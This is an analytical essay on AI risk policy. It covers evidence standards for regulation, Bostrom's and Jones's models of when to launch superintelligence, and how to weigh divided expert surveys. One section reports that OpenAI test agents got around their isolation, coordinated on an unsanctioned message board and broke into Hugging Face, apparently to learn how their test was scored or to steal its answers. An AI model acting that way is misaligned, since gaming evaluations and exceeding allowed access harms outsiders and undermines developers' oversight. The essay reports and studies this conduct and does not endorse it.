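"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals "speculative" because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though research might settle it. The paper compares this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. This is a good reason to fund research before imposing restrictions. But the astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance with seven years to spare. If the worst warnings about superintelligence are right, the decisive observation would come only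 after somebody had built a superintelligent system.

### Present harms and the charge of distraction

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought it drew attention away from harms already under way. The strongest version of their argument is that a legislature has less time for these harms if it spends that time on superintelligence. Present harms have victims whom a court can name, and lawmakers often know what would help them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, bias and privacy violations among the harms already occurring.

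Many scientists found the case for acting only on demonstrated harm persuasive. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in 2023 that such warnings suit technology companies, presumably because companies are more comfortable discussing future machines than answering for their current products.

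Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious each would be.

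The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table compares opinions about *present* harms between people who saw those headlines and the control group. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
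|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How serious would they be? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| How serious would they be? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

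Only one of the seven results suggests that discussing existential risks distracts people from present harms, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger American sample. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

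This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about biased software, but much weaker evidence about governments. Survey respondents can give every danger a high rating, but a parliament can't debate every bill and a foundation can't fund every project. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, research money and regulators' attention.

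For those institutions, critics would have to show that the warnings caused the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the warnings increase hype and investment, which then crowd out work on those harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry. That seems at least as plausible, though nobody appears to have measured how much money or legislative time has moved from present harms to the risks described in the warnings.

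People who care most about present harms should also be wary of demanding proof before action, because their opponents demand it too. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination. But it is often hard to detect. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs.

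### How much evidence to require

The Helberg quotation comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues that setting a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever meeting it. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* both describe the evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long. Casper and colleagues think part of the dilemma goes away once one distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing enough can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

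They also doubt that the existing evidence is a fair sample. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine began threatening some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because a jury may read the document. An uneventful record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times and broke apart on its tenth launch.

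Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures to produce better evidence. In condensed form, they are:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems, including those they use only internally.
- Developers would document what each system is for, its size, the computing power they use, their security, and how they would shut the system down.
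- They would assess the risks, have outsiders do the same, plan how to reduce them, monitor systems after release and promptly report serious incidents.
- Regulators would see all these documents and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's records with its competitors'.
- The law would protect and reward whistleblowers, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

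None of these measures assumes that any particular danger is real. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of paperwork negligible compared with the risks. That is probably true of registration but less clearly true of outside assessments, which could delay a release by weeks. Some worry that such rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is not a good reason to withhold it from them.

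The work Casper and colleagues criticised included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its programme too vague and objected that five of the co-authors had not disclosed ties to AI companies. Bommasani and a larger group have since made more specific proposals and declared such ties. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They would also give legal protection to outside researchers who try in good faith to break a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service often forbid. These proposals are quite close to what Casper and colleagues asked for.

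The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as evidence, which varies by field. Medical regulators look for randomized trials, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a broad standard that includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with historical cases. Under that standard, a government could act on an alarming test result before anyone was hurt. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kinds of regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

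Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted policy to rest on empirical evidence, but the newsletter Transformer also quotes him as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The two statements are compatible if evidence can come from an event short of a catastrophe, and an event of that sort happened in July 2026.

### The July break-in as a test

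On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and initially said they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

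This difference affects the remedy. A company can hide the answers better if agents are only looking for them, but it probably has to change the training if that is what made agents search for whatever determines their score. METR had already asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, and it had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major companies.

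On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

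Amodei cited the break-in as a reason to slow down, and Sanders's office cited it when announcing his proposed ban. Someone who prefers to wait can answer that the damage was limited, that better security is the obvious remedy, and that California did not need a new law to take OpenAI to court.

The incident still fits poorly with the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, and they rely on organizations to screen out unreliable systems before then. But these agents were still being tested when they harmed a company that had never agreed to use them.

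The lawsuit also makes it harder to separate punishing harm from preventing it. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" partly because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure. If he wins, a court could use liability, the tool that sceptics of precaution prefer, to restrain a company over harm that hasn't happened. OpenAI's defence that every major laboratory has the same problem is also, if true, an unintended argument for rules that bind all of them.

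Whether July counts as a demonstration depends on what a government wanted to see:

| What a government might require | Did the July incident show it? |
|---|---|
| AI agents can seriously disobey their developer | Yes |
| Disobedient agents can harm outsiders | Yes, on a limited scale |
| Developers can fail to notice in time | Yes, for nearly two weeks |
| Such agents can cause damage on a national scale | No |
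| People can permanently lose control of AI | No |

The last of these can't serve as a condition for acting, because nobody would be able to act afterwards. The fourth could, but waiting for it would mean accepting serious harm first. A government that promises to respond to demonstrated harm without saying which harm can always decide that the latest incident was too small. Bommasani's group recommends settling this beforehand with if-then commitments. If a government had adopted one before July, it could have required stricter isolation of agents in testing as soon as METR reported.

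The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states jointly demanded that OpenAI give an account of the breach. OpenAI held most of the evidence, the situation Casper and colleagues wanted their reporting rules to prevent.

### Waiting for an accident

Some people who favour a ban have their own reason to wait, which is that a serious accident might persuade politicians if careful argument doesn't. Accidents at nuclear power stations turned many voters against nuclear power. The July break-in was a small test of this theory. It helped to change Amodei's mind and led to a lawsuit, but by early December it had not produced a ban or a binding limit on the pace of development. A larger accident might have more effect, but it would also do more harm.

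Vredenburgh's moral objection is that an official who hopes for an accident uses its victims as a means. This doesn't apply to a regulator who keeps safety rules loose to encourage economic growth, and who may foresee accidents but doesn't want them. Under the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers accept, causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible when intending it would not be, even though the victims are hurt equally either way.

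Most people who want demonstrated harm before regulation don't want the harm to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want defences in place before an accident. But any policy that waits for injury before acting requires some people to be hurt first, usually without their consent. A government can reduce the burden on victims by accepting failed safety tests and near misses as evidence, and by making companies insure against the damage they might do.

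People also learn little from accidents when a danger grows slowly. In Vredenburgh's example, a bank that ran short of cash before the financial crisis could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. If hospitals, armies and power companies come to depend on the same few AI systems, they may likewise just switch to a backup after each small breakdown, until a breakdown affects the backups too.

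## The case that delay costs lives

If societies wait for an accident before acting, some people will get hurt, but holding AI back to prevent accidents may also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age, and a superintelligence might find ways to treat both. If it could, each year of delay would allow up to 62 million preventable deaths. Sunstein's complaint that extreme caution gives up "miracles" is strongest here, and people who want to develop AI quickly conclude that caution isn't the safe option.

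The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his early warnings about human extinction, makes this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the patient probably has only months to live. He rejects the more common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. In answer to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

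He is right that refusing the operation isn't safe either. But a failed heart operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, while a failed superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who would have refused. Most objections to his argument are based on this difference.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

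(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

In reply to a reader's comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. The model shows only the levels of risk at which average life expectancy rises, and an average can be high even if almost everyone can expect to die. At a 90% risk of extinction, the average is 140 years, but each person faces a 90% chance of dying at once and a 10% chance of living for many centuries.

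### How long to wait

In the next model, people can wait while research makes superintelligence safer. If a launch today carried a 20% risk of extinction and research lowered that risk by a tenth each year, a year's wait would cut the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch today, so waiting would also lower the average person's chance of survival by about two points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by five points, and the best delay is over nine years.

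In general, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the answer is negative, the best time is now. Here are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
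|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the launch gets hardly any safer, and if it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. The longest delays are best when research is slow but still makes enough progress to be worth waiting for. Even at the best time to launch, the risk can be very high. If it starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

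But the model overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses the same 2.5% annual chance of death for everybody, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. The real number is about 62 million, because most people are young enough to have a good chance of surviving the next decade. Using realistic death rates in the same formula lengthens the eight-month delay to roughly a decade.

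Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people care about. The next table shows the best delay when research lowers the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds another.

| Assumption | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
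| Life after launch is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years matters more than the table suggests. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year.

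The last row accounts for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, but only mildly. Someone with the preferences Bostrom uses would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But they would take the bet if the chance of winning were 60%, which many people would surely refuse.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research has made steady progress so far, and Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a superintelligence, because they could test the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Research then lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for three and a half months, at 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. The risk falls by 30% in those three and a half months, compared with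 23% over the five years before.

In this scenario, the best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and about 16 months if it starts at 50%. If developers could also shorten the first five years, they should skip them entirely and pause for about 16 months with the finished system, whichever the starting risk. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then slow down before using it widely. He adds that they should decide when to launch based on test results instead of fixing a date in advance, so that they can change their plans as they learn more.

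This scenario's conclusion depends on rates of progress that are guesses. The scenario also assumes that a superintelligence can't do harm until somebody launches it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them, and a more capable system might do far more damage during testing.

The pause also requires a developer that is far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to do safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that nobody has a lead of more than a few months. If every company rushes to build advanced AI, several may get there together, and none of them will want to slow down before deploying it.

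He is more worried about pauses by governments. A pause that comes too early may use up the public's patience before a pause would do the most good. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could jump ahead suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but most have a counterpart in the case against launching too early, since a premature launch is harder to undo than a premature pause.

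### Growth against extinction

Bostrom counts benefits mostly in years of life. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with money. He imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, a figure he freely admits is made up. People should keep running the AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

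In the US, the usual official methods value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 6 for the left side. The right side is 10, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the left side rises. They should switch the AI off when the left side reaches 10.

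How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula for how much better off people are when they consume more. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. A number called γ (gamma) measures how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the last, and people stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

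The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the AI has a 2% chance each year of ending humanity instead of 1%, the right side of the formula is 5, and nobody should switch it on at all, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones also considers a risk that people run only once, when they adopt the AI. The last three columns show the largest such risk worth taking.

| γ | Total risk accepted in the first model | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
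|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last three columns) | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. Longer life justifies much more risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, and since people are risking years of life to gain years of life, the gain doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. If γ is at least 2, the case for taking large risks depends almost entirely on medicine, and an AI that only made people rich would not be worth a 10% chance of extinction.

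Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for spending on safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, a country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

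People who want to hurry have as much reason to support spending on safety research as people who want to slow down. In Bostrom's example, where the risk starts at 50%, if better-funded research lowered the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 3%.

### Whether the cures would come

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could defeat ageing. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect even a successful treatment to spread slowly, and Bostrom notes that clinical trials take years. But these doubts make little difference in his simple model. Suppose a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise it stays at 40. The average is then 176 years, and launching still comes out ahead in the model at any risk of extinction below 77%. That should make people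 more suspicious of the model, because a large enough benefit can justify a probable extinction even when the benefit is unlikely.

A stronger objection is that medicine may be able to slow aging without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would greatly change the timing. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained about this.

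Narrower AI systems might also find many of the cures, and Aguirre's version of a ban would let companies keep building those systems. Delay would therefore cause only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and other medicine would not. That number could still be very large, but it is smaller than 170,000 a day. Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence has a good reason to support medical AI, because each disease it cures reduces the number of deaths that delay would cause.

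### Who gains from speed

Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. In Bostrom's formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. He expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, since grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might hurry for their grandparents'.

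This argument works only if the treatments reach poor people. Suppose a superintelligence extends life to 1,400 years for a tenth of the population and changes nothing for the rest. Average life expectancy is again 176 years, so under the model a launch is still worthwhile at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives and gaining nothing. A government that took the argument about the worst off seriously would have to guarantee poor people access before the launch, while they still had some influence over it.

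### Future generations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He says this way of counting could be part of a more plausible view, but he doesn't claim that it is correct. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because if humanity survives, there may be vastly more people in the future than there are today. A 50-year delay would harm them very little compared with extinction, which would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

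Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the best delay. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In the model, though, about a quarter of the people alive today would die during the wait.

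Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI would lengthen the lives of every later generation too, someone who hardly discounts the future might accept an extinction risk of 90%. But this result assumes a choice between using AI now and never using it. If people can make AI safer first, later generations get the longer lives anyway, so they gain almost nothing from haste.

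In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that counting the interests of future generations in full could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government couldn't impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Their argument is a good reason not to let future people outweigh everyone else, but it doesn't justify ignoring them.

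People alive today also want humanity to continue. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Most people would call that a disaster, yet Bostrom's model would count it as no loss. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

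In the models, a 10% chance that everybody dies also counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. The risk of extinction does seem worse, since the survivors of any smaller disaster could rebuild.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström is appalled that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks most people would reject the whole idea if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy answer to any critic, namely that he was only exploring one set of assumptions.

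Bostrom replied to similar complaints that a doctor can work out the risks of an operation without deciding whether the patient should have it. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but a less convincing one of how the paper presents them, because in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if one ignores future generations. A minister who read only the abstract could easily take the paper as advice to hurry.

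Delay is also imposed on people who never consented to it. A woman dying of cancer did not agree to wait ten years for a cure, and she will not live to benefit from the extra safety. In many countries she can ask for an experimental drug, because the main danger is to herself. But she could not try a superintelligence without exposing everyone else to the danger, so other people have a much stronger claim to be asked than they do over the drug.

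## How much weight a divided field of experts deserves

People who want a say in whether to risk building superintelligence need some idea of how large the risk is. They have to rely on experts, whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Voters who read the technical papers to see who is right will soon reach claims they can't check.

They can still ask which experts deserve more trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

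- how well the experts answer each other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- their credentials, and what others in the field think of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

### Arguments, numbers and credentials

Most claims in a technical debate are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only insiders can check them. But an outsider can notice when one expert rebuts every objection and the other only repeats the original claim. Goldman treats the rebuttals as a modest sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are weaker signs, because people can practise them.

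Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Across all topics, pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 against 5.47), but that is no reason to believe them, since an argument with more premises has more places where it could be wrong.

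Counting experts is also less informative than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and that each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real than if it isn't. Five independent warnings double the odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which raises the probability to 78%. If four of the experts warn only because they trust the first, the odds double just once, to 2:9, and the probability is 18%.

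AI experts' opinions are presumably only partly independent. Many worried researchers have read the same few authors, and many sceptics learned the same methods from the same teachers. The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* therefore provide much less evidence than 1,171 separate investigations would, though more than one person's opinion. Goldman adds that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

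Credentials don't settle the matter either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and LeCun rejects the warnings that the other two have signed. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks people by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field in question. This works for climate science, her main example. For AI, the relevant field could be building neural networks, studying how they misbehave, or predicting how societies respond to new technology, and a leader in one of these may be a beginner in another.

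Anderson would also have laypeople check three other things:

- Honesty: whether an expert has conflicts of interest or a history of misleading statements.
- Responsibility: whether the expert shares data, submits to peer review and answers objections.
- Consensus: whether trustworthy experts mostly agree.

She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily apply her criteria to global warming. They are harder to apply to AI because honest and responsible experts take both sides. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. That is good advice about what to believe, but a government can't suspend its decision in the same way.

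Some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives reasons to doubt that novices can reliably reach a better-justified view when experts conflict. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts making judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely than novices to be right, and have much the same biases. His argument applies better to forecasts of extinction than to claims about how today's models behave, which researchers can test.

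### What the surveys asked

Surveys should at least show how opinion in the field divides, but they have produced very different headlines. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her co-authors asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Half the respondents answered 5% or more. Semafor's headline, "Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity," left out disempowerment and made the researchers' median answer sound like a view they all shared.

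Grace's team invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer". The survey is also old for this field, and its respondents had never seen AI agents break into another company.

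To avoid that framing, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In June and July 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. In answer to another question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

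One member of the team summarized this result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* (Karanam). The title goes further than the survey question allows. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now. The team also counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety problems and disempowerment separately from existential risk. Those four categories and existential risk together account for at most 12% of the answers, which is still a small minority.

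Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but a newspaper could describe people who hold both as either concerned about the risks or skeptical of them.

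Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI. Some respondents saw it as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. People who held the tool view tended to know less about safety research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gain control.

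Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be part of the explanation, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions hardly changed. The safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others.

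The highest numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study associated with MIT that surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of 826 people invited through channels the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Of the whole panel, 79% finished all three rounds.

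Each expert estimated the chance that each risk they knew about, from a list of 24, would cause a catastrophe within five years. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" precautions, that figure fell to 12%, but the average estimate for every risk was still at least 5%.

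These numbers are much less alarming once one reads the definition of a catastrophe, which could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or serious worldwide damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues had planned to set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

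| Who answered | What they estimated or chose | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI authors, 2023 | Probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| 4,260 AI authors, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3% said existential risk |
| 111 AI professionals and students | Agreement with nine statements | 77% want researchers to be concerned, 43% call the risks overstated |
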